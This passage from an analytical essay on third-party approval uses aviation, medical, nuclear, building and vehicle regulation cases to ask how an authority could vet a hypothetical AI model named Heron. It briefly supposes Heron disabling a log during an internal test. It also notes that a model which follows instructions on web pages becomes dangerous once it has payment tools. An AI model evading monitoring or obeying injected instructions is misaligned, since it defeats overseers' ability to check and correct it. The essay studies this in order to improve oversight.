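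The FAA could also have reviewed the most novel features itself and delegated the routine ones, but it would have needed to know which were novel. The panel found it unclear how anyone chose what to show the FAA's engineers, whereas some other authorities publish criteria such as novelty and importance to safety. If what counted as routine depended on Boeing's own description, calling MCAS part of Speed Trim could have kept the FAA from reviewing it, even if no one lied about how it worked.

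### The sensor that nobody had to recheck

Because the 737 MAX was a new version of an approved aircraft, Boeing had to show only that the changes and the areas they affected met the rules. Parts of the design and its approval dated back to 1967. The sensor that measured the wing's angle was the same as on the previous 737, and none of the changes affected it, so the rules did not require it to be reassessed.

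But the sensor affected MCAS, which the previous model did not have. On the MAX, a false reading could cause MCAS to push the nose towards the ground. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that reviewers also examine any area that affects a change.

Reusing an earlier approval is often sensible because rechecking every part of an aircraft after each modification would take years, and a part with a long service record may be safer than a new one. The panel found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules on modified aircraft, and that these rules worked well for separate changes but badly for the combined effect of many changes and for how pilots and software interact. Boeing also did not identify MCAS as needing a check against the newer rule on how crews use equipment, so nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with it.

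*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Yet the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An inspector who checked only whether everyone had followed the procedure would have found little to report.

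The FAA still depended on Boeing's help after the crashes. While the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, it ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

### A surgical gel that did not exist

The FAA could at least fly the aircraft. Someone who approves a plan for an experiment, such as the plan for testing Heron, has only a description of what will happen. American medicine has approved experiments on people this way for decades. Institutional review boards, committees of at least five people with varied backgrounds, must approve most such studies before they begin. Some belong to universities, while others are independent companies that researchers hire.

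The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the independent boards undercover. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a gel for surgeons to leave inside women's bodies after operations. The gel resembled several examples of "significant risk" devices in FDA guidance. According to *Human research subjects protection* (Reynolds, 2009), the investigators based the fake study on a real proposal that a review had rejected a few years earlier.

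The investigators sent the plan to three boards, and two turned it down. *Sting Operation Exposes Gaps in Oversight of Human Experiments* (2012) identifies the two that refused as Argus in Arizona and Fox in Illinois. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions. When the investigators called afterwards, an employee at one board described the plan as "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest thing he had ever seen there.

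The third board, Coast in Colorado, approved the study by seven votes to none. It asked for small edits, including a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. Coast relied on the investigators' false claim that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no record of this, but Coast did not check. It recorded in its minutes that the gel was "probably very safe" and needed no risk assessment.

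Coast seems to have been lax. Its members did not need special expertise to search a database or ask for the animal results. PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing* reports a congressman's statement that Coast had approved all 356 study plans it reviewed in the previous five years. As an invented example, if one plan in 20 had deserved refusal and Coast had caught half of those, it would have refused about nine. The approval record may make Coast look laxer than it was, because a board can require improvements and then approve the revised plan. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* quotes a later statement from Coast that it had thought its members' professional credentials protected the system.

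One approval out of three cannot show how common such carelessness was among boards, because the sample was tiny and the GAO had deliberately chosen boards that asked for less paperwork at the start. But an applicant who wants an easy board can choose one in the same way.

None of the three boards questioned the forged licence or the researcher's invented career. Two refused the plan because it contained too little evidence that the gel was safe. An approver can therefore stop a dishonest applicant by asking for the results behind each claim, even without noticing the dishonesty. This approach has limits. The investigators gave up when they lacked the expertise to answer the boards' questions, but the developer of a frontier model would have plenty of experts who could write a convincing answer.

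The investigators also created a fake review board and advertised it with the promise "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan for a study involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. The investigators registered the board with the Department of Health and Human Services, then named it in an application on behalf of their fake device company. The department approved the application, which made the fake company eligible to apply for federal research money.

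Three officials handled about 300 registrations and 300 applications a month, or around ten a day each. That left about 50 minutes for each one if they did nothing else. The law required the department to consider whether the board named in an application was adequate, but the head of the office said he would need more staff to do so. Other officials said that further checks would not be worthwhile even with more staff, because anyone who lied would probably be caught when they applied for funding.

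That answer overlooked how other people used the department's approval. The fake company put its approval number on its website, and representatives of one of the boards that refused the gel said the number had made the company seem more credible. An AI developer could likewise present any auditor on an official register as vetted by the government.

### Fukushima and the regulator that had to ask

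Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. Bribes or the hope of an industry job can cause it, but it can also happen to an honest official who has nobody to ask except the company. That official may want to be strict, but the company's engineers define the problem, do the calculations and say which remedies are practical.

In March 2011, a tsunami cut off power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators, partly because the regulators lacked expertise. The regulators had postponed some new safety rules and let operators choose whether to follow others. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), resisted stricter rules through the industry's association because they could interrupt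 the company's operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

One of the commission's examples concerns the loss of all electrical power, which is what happened at Fukushima. In the early 1990s, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told operators that they did not need to plan for a long blackout. It then had the operators, who would have had to pay for extra protection, write the official explanation of why such planning was unnecessary.

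TEPCO also controlled when the regulator learnt about the tsunami risk. In 2008 it calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, which it had prepared only for waves of less than six. It gave the regulator this estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

Lack of knowledge only partly explains the regulators' failure at Fukushima. The commission found that they had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all power, so they had enough information to demand action. Their agency also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, and some former officials took jobs in the industry. The regulators were both poorly informed and lax, and nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the two.

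The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also describes cases, separate from MCAS, in which FAA experts judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and FAA managers overruled them after Boeing objected. The agency already had the knowledge in those cases, so more engineers would not have helped unless managers listened to them.

The two problems need different remedies. A ban on moving to industry can make an official less eager to please a future employer, but it does not help the official follow the company's calculations. It may even leave the regulator with less expertise by discouraging people with industry experience from joining. A regulator that depends on the applicant's knowledge needs a second source, such as its own laboratory or an outside expert with access to the original data.

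### What only the developer knows

A developer has sole access to many facts about a closed AI model like Heron, unless it chooses or is forced to share them.

| What the developer knows | Why an approver might miss it | How a mistaken approval could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Results of its own tests, including ones it stopped or repeated | It chooses which results to report | The decisive fact is withheld or scattered |
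| What the model saw in training | A good score may come from having seen the test questions | The decisive fact is withheld or scattered |
| How the model has behaved inside the company | The records are huge and confidential, so the developer's staff search them | The applicant's employees do the checking |
| Which version, tools and safeguards customers get | One product name can cover many versions | A change after the review goes unreported |
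| How a new model differs from the last approved one | The developer decides what to call a minor update | The approver relies on an earlier approval |

Suppose Heron once disabled a log during an internal test, and the developer's staff classified this as a software fault. If the same staff write the summary for the authority, the incident may appear as one of 300 faults, without the detail that would alarm a specialist. The authority could ask for every record, but it would need its own tools and staff to read millions of them. It would probably do better to choose a random sample and search that itself, as the second team in Gujarat did when it rechecked a fifth of the auditors' readings. However, a sample could easily miss a single event.

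Software is easier to change after a review than an aircraft is. Heron's developer could give it a new tool or loosen a filter overnight without changing the underlying model or its name. Each change might look small, as the extension of MCAS did, and the old approval might seem to cover it. The danger may also lie in a part that stayed the same. A tendency to follow instructions found on web pages does little harm in a model that can only write text, but it becomes dangerous once the model can send money. An authority that examined only the new payment tool would make the same mistake as the reviewers who had no reason to recheck the sensor.

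Outsiders can learn more about an open-weight model than about a closed one, because they can test it without the developer's permission and confirm that two copies are identical. They still cannot see the developer's unpublished test results or internal records, and often do not know what the model was trained on.

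## Does technical competence make third-party sign-off more reliable?

Few FAA engineers dealt with Boeing, and some were new to the work. When an approver does not understand what it approves, one remedy is to give it more expertise. How much this helps depends on the kind of expertise it gains and whether it can bear the consequences of acting on what it notices.

An auditor of Heron could be competent in at least four ways. It could understand how language models work in general. It could be skilled at inspection, which includes spotting doctored records and getting nervous employees to talk. It could know Heron from earlier audits. Or it could have good tools, such as software that searches millions of internal records. An auditor can have one of these strengths without the others. For example, a professor of machine learning may be easy to fool, and a veteran fraud investigator may not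 know which of Heron's test results are worrying.

### What factory auditors write down

Many Western brands hire private firms to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors looked for violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours, wages and fire safety, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting features such as its industry could not explain differences between the audits. They also adjusted for the year and for how many times the company had audited the factory before.

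| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Best-trained team member has taken one more course | +0.14 |
| Someone on the team has a graduate degree | No significant change |
| All-female team instead of all-male | +0.35 |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | Almost +0.5 |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| Factory or its agent pays instead of the brand | −0.6 |

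The courses that mattered taught inspection skills, such as interpreting national labour law and detecting a manipulated payroll. Training in a particular certification scheme or a brand's own programme had no detectable effect. A graduate degree had no detectable effect either, but 87% of teams had no member with a master's, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Years of service helped auditors record more violations at first, but the effect then levelled off. Going by Short and colleagues' rounded coefficients, a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company would record roughly a fifth more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. The next five years would add little. Managers told the researchers that auditors learn tricks over time, such as how to tell that a factory employs children even when none are there during the audit.

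The results on gender may have more to do with access to information than with technical skill. Most workers in these industries are women and most managers are men. Auditors said in interviews that female workers talk more openly to female auditors, but that some male managers find it hard to do so, which would favour a mixed team. Other research suggests that women in bureaucratic jobs apply rules more strictly than men. It is not possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

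Who pays for the audit has as large an effect as about four training courses. A brand that sent better-trained auditors but made the factory pay for them could therefore end up with much the same report as before. None of these effects is huge, and the company did not assign auditors at random. It chose them mainly for their languages and availability, which makes serious bias less likely. Short and colleagues could not rule it out, however, and called for randomised trials.

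### Inspectors who apply the same rules differently

Government inspectors, who have no clients to please, also vary a great deal. The FDA inspects drug factories under broad manufacturing guidelines that leave much to the inspector's judgement. *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, 2011) found that FDA inspectors differed considerably, depending partly on their training and experience.

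An earlier draft of the study, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, reports data on 14,162 inspections of 3,753 factories by 783 investigators from 1990 to 2003. The researchers measured how often an inspection ended in the FDA's most serious result, which leads to a sanction such as a warning letter, a recall or a seizure. They adjusted for the kinds of drug each factory made, its previous inspection result and the reason for the visit. Some investigators were still 30% more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely.

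Recent practice made investigators tougher. An investigator who had done ten inspections in the past 12 months was 20 percentage points more likely to report the most serious result than one who had done five. Inspections from the year before that had no such effect, perhaps because investigators lose skills they do not practice.

The effect of training depended on the course. Investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were about 26 percentage points more likely to report the most serious result. Those who had taken one on making active ingredients were about 33 points less likely to report it, and those who had taken one on pre-approval inspections were about 22 points less likely, though the evidence for this last effect was weaker. These effects are surprisingly large for training courses and come from a draft, so their direction is more trustworthy than their size.

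The inspection records alone can't establish that the sterilisation course worked and the other two backfired. Fewer sanctions could mean fewer mistakes, because an investigator who understands how a factory makes an active ingredient may recognise that an odd-looking procedure is harmless. They could also mean that she has come to see things from the industry's side.

Inconsistency among inspectors does harm even if the average inspector is about right. Manufacturers and FDA investigators told Macher and colleagues that companies avoid improving their production methods. A factory that changes nothing can argue that the last investigator accepted its process, whereas a change brings a new inspection and perhaps a stricter investigator. An AI developer whose auditors disagreed with one another would have a similar reason to leave a working but imperfect safeguard alone.

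### Why more violations do not mean a better audit

Suppose a factory has ten real faults. One auditor records six faults, all of them real. Another records nine, but four are misunderstandings and only five are real. A study that counted violations would rank the second auditor higher. In terms of the earlier formula, competence should raise the chance of refusing an unsafe system without raising the chance of refusing a safe one, and a count of violations doesn't separate these two effects.

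Counts also don't measure how serious each violation is. On the auditing company's form, inadequate first-aid supplies and a locked exit each counted as one item. Short and colleagues recall a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 under a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Judged by counts, an auditor who found five trivial faults and missed the exits would have scored better than one who found only the exits.

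To learn whether inspectors are right, researchers need to compare their verdicts with a later outcome that the inspectors do not control. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) used medical device recalls, covering 4,767 FDA inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years. Ball told *Today's Medical Developments* that a fall in violations might simply mean a plant had improved, and that recalls are a more objective measure because they are hard to manipulate. Recalls are still an imperfect measure, since a conscientious manufacturer may recall a product that a careless one would leave on the market.

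The inspectors' verdicts did contain information about the risk of a recall. One statistical model in the study's online appendix left out the inspector's history at the plant. In that model, plants judged to need no action had a recall rate roughly a third lower than plants given the most serious verdict.

Investigators' general experience had almost no effect on how well their inspection results predicted recalls, even though they had done an average of about 23 inspections at other plants and some had done more than 100. This seems at odds with the drug-factory study, in which recent practice made investigators report more serious problems. Perhaps busy investigators become stricter without becoming more accurate. But the findings may not conflict, because the drug-factory study measured recent inspections and this one measured an accumulated total.

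### Knowing a plant too well

An investigator's experience with a particular plant was associated with a higher risk of recalls. Ball and colleagues found that, whatever the inspection result, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. The inspection result also became an unreliable guide to future recalls.

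The returning investigators were about as likely as newcomers to give the most serious result, so they had not obviously become more lenient, although the estimate is imprecise. Siemsen suggested in INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) that familiarity may let a plant relax its standards. A manager who has watched the same person inspect twice knows which rooms she visits and which records she asks for, and can neglect the rest. An evaluator who ran the same tests on every version of Heron would be just as predictable.

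The researchers found almost no link between a plant's previous inspection results and how often an investigator had been there, so the pattern probably doesn't arise from the FDA repeatedly sending the same people to troubled plants. Plants that made the highest-risk devices did have more repeat visitors, but the analysis adjusts for that. The pattern also held after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between investigators.

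An investigator's knowledge of the plant may not itself be the problem. About 73% of the repeat visits had no inspection by another investigator in between, and those visits account for the higher risk. When an investigator came back after someone else had inspected the plant, the risk of a recall was about 40% lower, according to the estimate in the appendix. Only 423 inspections were of this kind, so the estimate may be unreliable. But it suggests that an investigator can safely return to a plant if someone else has inspected it in the meantime.

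*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found the same pattern in Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than a repeat inspector did on a second visit, and the gap was wider when the previous inspector had been there more often. The gap arose partly because some inspectors are stricter than others and partly because newcomers had fresher eyes. Among the factory auditors it was only 4%, perhaps because bringing back one member of a team matters less than bringing back the only inspector.

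According to INFORMS, researchers estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 device recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel costs. They projected this from past inspections, and nobody had tried the policy at the time.

### The Grenfell certificates

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through cladding panels with a flammable plastic core. The manufacturer, Arconic, had a certificate for the panels from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body that assesses building products. The national accreditation service, UKAS, had accredited the BBA.

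In the 2008 certificate, the BBA told readers they could regard the panels as meeting the surface fire rating that official guidance then recommended for tall buildings. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) explains why this was misleading. Builders could rivet the panels flat or, as at Grenfell, fold them into box-like cassettes, which performed far worse in a fire. Arconic had known this from tests in 2004 but did not give the BBA the results. The inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger. Arconic rejects the claim that it sold an unsafe product.

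A small part of the tower's insulation was Kooltherm K15, made by Kingspan. For years the company relied on a 2005 fire test of a single wall, even though it changed the product in 2006. In 2009 LABC, which represents local councils' building inspectors, issued Kingspan a certificate that wrongly described K15 as a material of limited combustibility. The inquiry found that LABC's assessors had failed to scrutinise Kingspan's claims and had adopted wording that Kingspan suggested.

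The inquiry blamed the manufacturers' success in misleading the market largely on the BBA's incompetence, but also on its failure to stick to its own checks and its willingness to accommodate customers. A competent assessor would have asked for a test of each form of the panel. But the BBA also had an incentive to accommodate manufacturers, because it needed to attract and keep them as paying customers. And a certificate for one product could not establish that a building was safe, because fire safety depends on how the whole wall fits together.

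Accreditation did not correct any of this. The inquiry found that UKAS's assessments lacked rigour and that it did not always follow up the failings it noticed. UKAS's check of the BBA and the BBA's check of Arconic both missed the fault, so a builder who relied on them was falsely reassured.

### A mathematical flaw in certified chips

Security chips go through some of the most demanding certification of any commercial product. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, a licensed laboratory checks a chip against a written list of security claims, and a government body then issues the certificate. In October 2017, a research team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic revealed ROCA, a serious flaw in a software library that the German manufacturer Infineon supplied with its chips. Some of the chips had passed both Common Criteria evaluation at a high level and the US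 government's test for cryptographic products.

Infineon's library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption. An RSA key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who works out the primes can impersonate the key's owner or read their messages. This should be practically impossible if the primes are random. To save time, the library picked them from a much smaller set with a shared mathematical structure. An attacker who knew the structure could recover the primes from the public half of the key. For keys of a common length, the researchers estimated that this would cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing time. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

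The evaluators' expertise seems to have had a narrow gap, which was enough to let the flaw through. Infineon said that Germany's information security agency had certified the function as part of a larger library, and that nobody had discovered a mathematical weakness during certification. The evaluators were specialists, and were presumably good at the attacks they knew, such as measuring a chip's power consumption to extract its secrets. The detailed evaluation reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators analysed the structure of the primes and missed the flaw or were never asked to look. If they were never asked, the scope of the evaluation was partly to blame. Manufacturers pay for these evaluations, which gives evaluators an incentive to be lenient, but there is no evidence that leniency played a part.

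The researchers did not have Infineon's source code and found the flaw by comparing keys statistically instead. For an earlier study, they had generated tens of millions of keys on many kinds of card and software, and Infineon's stood out. Once they knew what to look for, a simple program could recognise a vulnerable key almost instantly.

According to Heron, this suggests that an authority should not rely on one kind of expertise. A team that had spent years looking for cyberattacks might approve a model with an unfamiliar fault that a statistician could find from the model's outputs. But the statistician would need a very large number of outputs, and the developer of a closed model can limit how many she gets.

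### The voting-machine laboratory

Ciber, a Colorado company, tested the software in most of the electronic voting machines that Americans used in the early 2000s. The manufacturers paid for the tests, and the reports were usually secret. An association of state election officials had approved the testing laboratories, which received little supervision afterwards.

In 2006 the federal Election Assistance Commission took over the accreditation of these laboratories and sent assessors to examine them. For the time being, it declined to accredit Ciber. The *New York Times* reported in January 2007 that the commission had found Ciber was not following its own quality-control procedures and could not document that it was doing all the required tests. Ciber said it had dealt with the problems, but later in 2007 it had still not satisfied the commission.

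The missing records make it impossible to tell whether Ciber lacked technical skill, because a laboratory that skips tests leaves the same empty file as one that does them well but writes nothing down. Ciber had little incentive to be strict, since a manufacturer would have gained nothing from a stricter laboratory and the public could not see the reports. The clearest failure was in supervision. Ciber had been testing voting machines for years before anyone checked its work in detail. The commission did not announce its decision before the November 2006 elections, in which many people voted on machines that Ciber had tested.

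In 2007 California hired teams of computer scientists to attack voting systems from three manufacturers. All the systems had passed federal testing, but the teams found serious weaknesses in every one. The federal tests mostly checked whether a machine met a list of requirements, whereas the California teams tried to break in. Better paperwork might therefore not have made the machines secure. An accreditation body can confirm that a laboratory has done every test on the list without knowing whether the list contains the right tests. This limitation also matters for any competence standard for AI auditors.

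### How skill and independence depend on each other

An auditor stops a dangerous product only if it notices the fault and then reports it, so the chance of stopping the product is roughly the chance of noticing the fault multiplied by the chance of reporting it once noticed. Skill mainly affects the first chance and independence the second. The figures below are invented.

| Auditor | Chance of noticing the fault | Chance of reporting it if noticed | Chance of stopping the product |
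|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled, dependent | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Skilled, dependent | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Less skilled, independent | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Skilled, independent | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The same training raises the chance of stopping the product by 40 percentage points if the auditor is independent, but by only 12 if it is not. Independence adds 63 points for the skilled auditor and 35 for the less skilled one. In this example, the less skilled, independent auditor does better than the skilled, dependent one, though that would change if only an expert could see the fault. If the less skilled, independent auditor noticed the fault 10% of the time, it would stop the product 10% of the time.

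Gujarat's pollution auditors were close to being a case of skilled reviewers who lacked independence. The FAA engineers were independent, but they heard about MCAS in fragments and didn't know enough to make use of their independence.

Skill and independence are not always as separate as the multiplication assumes. An expert with plenty of other clients can risk offending one, so skill may bring some independence. Skill can also help a dependent auditor write a more persuasive excuse for a pass. Short and colleagues estimated the effects of training and payment separately, so their results do not show whether training helps less when the factory pays. The case for an interaction between the two therefore rests mainly on reasoning about the two steps and on individual failures, where investigators knew the outcome before they looked for the cause.

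Choosing an auditor for independence can also mean choosing a less skilled one. Someone who has audited Heron three times knows where its records are and which explanations have turned out to be wrong, while a newcomer may spend half of a short evaluation learning this. The device inspections suggest a compromise in which the experienced auditor returns only after another team has done an audit. That requires at least two capable teams, and for some dangers in a frontier model there may be only one.

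## What do approvals of AI products already in use show?

Authorities have been approving AI products for years, so some of the evidence about prior approval can come from these products. Most of them do one job, such as marking a possible tumour on a scan or steering a car. China also reviews public chatbots before launch, and those are much more like Heron.

### How the FDA clears a device by comparison

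The largest record of approvals is in medicine. The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the previous year's total as 1,451. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology.

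Nearly all of them reached the market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of American law. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 out of 1,247, or 96%, on an earlier version of the list. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale, called a predicate, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same purpose. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. Officially, the FDA "clears" such a device and uses "approves" for a stricter route.

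The 510(k) route does not require a manufacturer to try the device on new patients. A company that sells software for reading scans can test it on stored scans instead, and some devices on the list have no reported clinical validation. Skipping tests on new patients makes sense for a slightly altered thermometer, because doctors already know how thermometers fail. A device with no predicate usually takes the De Novo route, where the manufacturer has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison to an existing device.

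The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, so a long chain of devices can rest on very little clinical evidence. As an invented example, suppose the first device in a chain finds 90% of tumours and each new one finds 3% fewer than the one before, a drop too small for a modest test to detect. After five steps, the latest device finds only 77%, even though every comparison looked acceptable, much as each change to the 737 MAX did. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) describes how these gaps in evidence pass down the chain.

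### Early recalls and missing studies

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Seventy-nine recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

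That comparison probably exaggerates how quickly AI devices go wrong. The general rate comes from a study of devices that the FDA authorised between 2008 and 2017, while many AI devices are much newer. The FDA authorised 253 AI devices in 2024, and none of those had been authorised for a full year by November 2024. Any later recalls had not happened yet, so early recalls look like a larger share of the total. About 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year.

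Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. But these companies may also sell more devices, which gives more doctors a chance to notice a fault.

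*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, makes the link with missing validation look weaker. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43 of them.

| Group of devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
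| Information about studies missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The raw recall rate was three times as high without a clinical study as with one, but most of this gap disappeared once Ren and colleagues accounted for the devices' other features. For a typical radiology device that combines software and hardware, their model estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with large uncertainty around both figures. Their headline result is that devices with missing information had a recall rate over time 1.39 times as high as devices with a study, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, which is consistent with no difference. Whether a device had hardware mattered far more to its recall rate than its study status did.

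The two studies also do not independently confirm each other, since both start from the FDA's list and largely cover the same devices. A manufacturer that skips clinical testing probably runs a higher risk of a recall, but nobody has established how much higher. The reported device studies also vary in quality. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices, and only four of those studies came with details of their design.

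The recall data are weak evidence on whether private reviewers are worse than the FDA. The agency lets accredited companies review some kinds of device on its behalf. Manufacturers had recalled 5.5% of the devices eligible for such review and 4.1% of the others, but after adjustment the eligible devices looked safer. A device could also be eligible without a private company having reviewed it.

Ren and colleagues found that, among recalled devices, the most common problem in safety reports was how people had used the device, or their failure to use it as the manufacturer expected. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports. A reviewer who checks software against stored scans cannot observe problems of this kind, such as a tired doctor using the software on the wrong kind of patient.

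### Why recalls are a poor count of wrong approvals

A recall requires somebody to notice a fault and trace it to the device. If software misses a few more tumours than its maker claimed, those patients will be diagnosed late, and most will blame bad luck or the radiologist. Manufacturers can also fix faults through software updates that nobody labels as recalls, which Lee and colleagues could not count. A bad device will also never be recalled if no hospital bought it.

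Other recalls do not imply that the FDA made a mistake. A recall can mean a corrected label or a software patch, with the device staying in use. The manufacturer may also have introduced the fault after clearance. In Lee and colleagues' data, 27 of the 182 recalls concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which a faulty part might cause, and these recalls probably had little to do with the AI.

A recall rate of 5% or 6% could therefore be higher or lower than the true share of false approvals. It also doesn't measure false refusals, because it covers only approved products.

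### Cruise in San Francisco

An authority may still depend on the company to find out what happened in a car crash, even though a crash is easier to notice than a missed tumour. On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise also had a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars are safe enough for public roads. City officials had opposed the expansion, partly because robotaxis kept stopping in the street and getting in the way of fire engines.

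On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at seven miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a minor crash is usually sensible and keeps the road clear for fire engines. The software had misclassified the crash as a side collision and did not register that someone was under the car. In August, regulators could have demanded a test of that situation, but only if someone had thought of it.

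The next day, a Cruise employee telephoned an analyst at the commission. In a sworn declaration to the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), the analyst stated that the employee described the car as having stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. He did not mention the dragging, show her the video or offer to show it. The commission asked for video on 5 October. Cruise supplied it on 19 October, according to another declaration to the commission. In the meantime, commission staff had learnt more about the crash from a meeting with the DMV, according to a later commission ruling.

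The DMV said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise said it had played the whole video. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 11 days after it received the full video. In January 2024, a law firm hired by Cruise reported that employees had tried to show regulators the full video but had trouble with the internet connection, and that they had not pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive anyone.

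In December, Fortune (2023) reported that the commission was alleging a cover-up and could fine Cruise about $1.5 million. Cruise first offered $75,000, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*. In June 2024 the commission settled for $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information (Carrier Management, 2024). The settlement also required Cruise to report monthly on cars that had stopped and hindered traffic, according to The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*. Cruise agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million in September 2024, and in November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

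The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. But the power to suspend a permit is only useful once the authority knows it has a reason to use it, and Cruise controlled most of that information for the first days after the crash. Whether the August vote was a false approval is debatable. One terrible crash does not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers overall, although the commission might have voted differently if it had known how the company would behave afterwards.

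### Tesla's driver assistance in the Netherlands

Manufacturers can sell driver-assistance systems in the United States without prior approval, but European countries require it. On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The system steers, brakes and accelerates. The driver can let go of the wheel but must watch the road and remains legally responsible. EU rules allow hands-free systems like this only on motorways, so the RDW used an exemption for new technology that does not fit the existing rules.

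The RDW did a lot of checking itself. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the review took more than 18 months and included over 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, and compared test cars with recent Teslas that did not have it. But the detailed results are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. The RDW has also weakened its claim about the system, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" by June.

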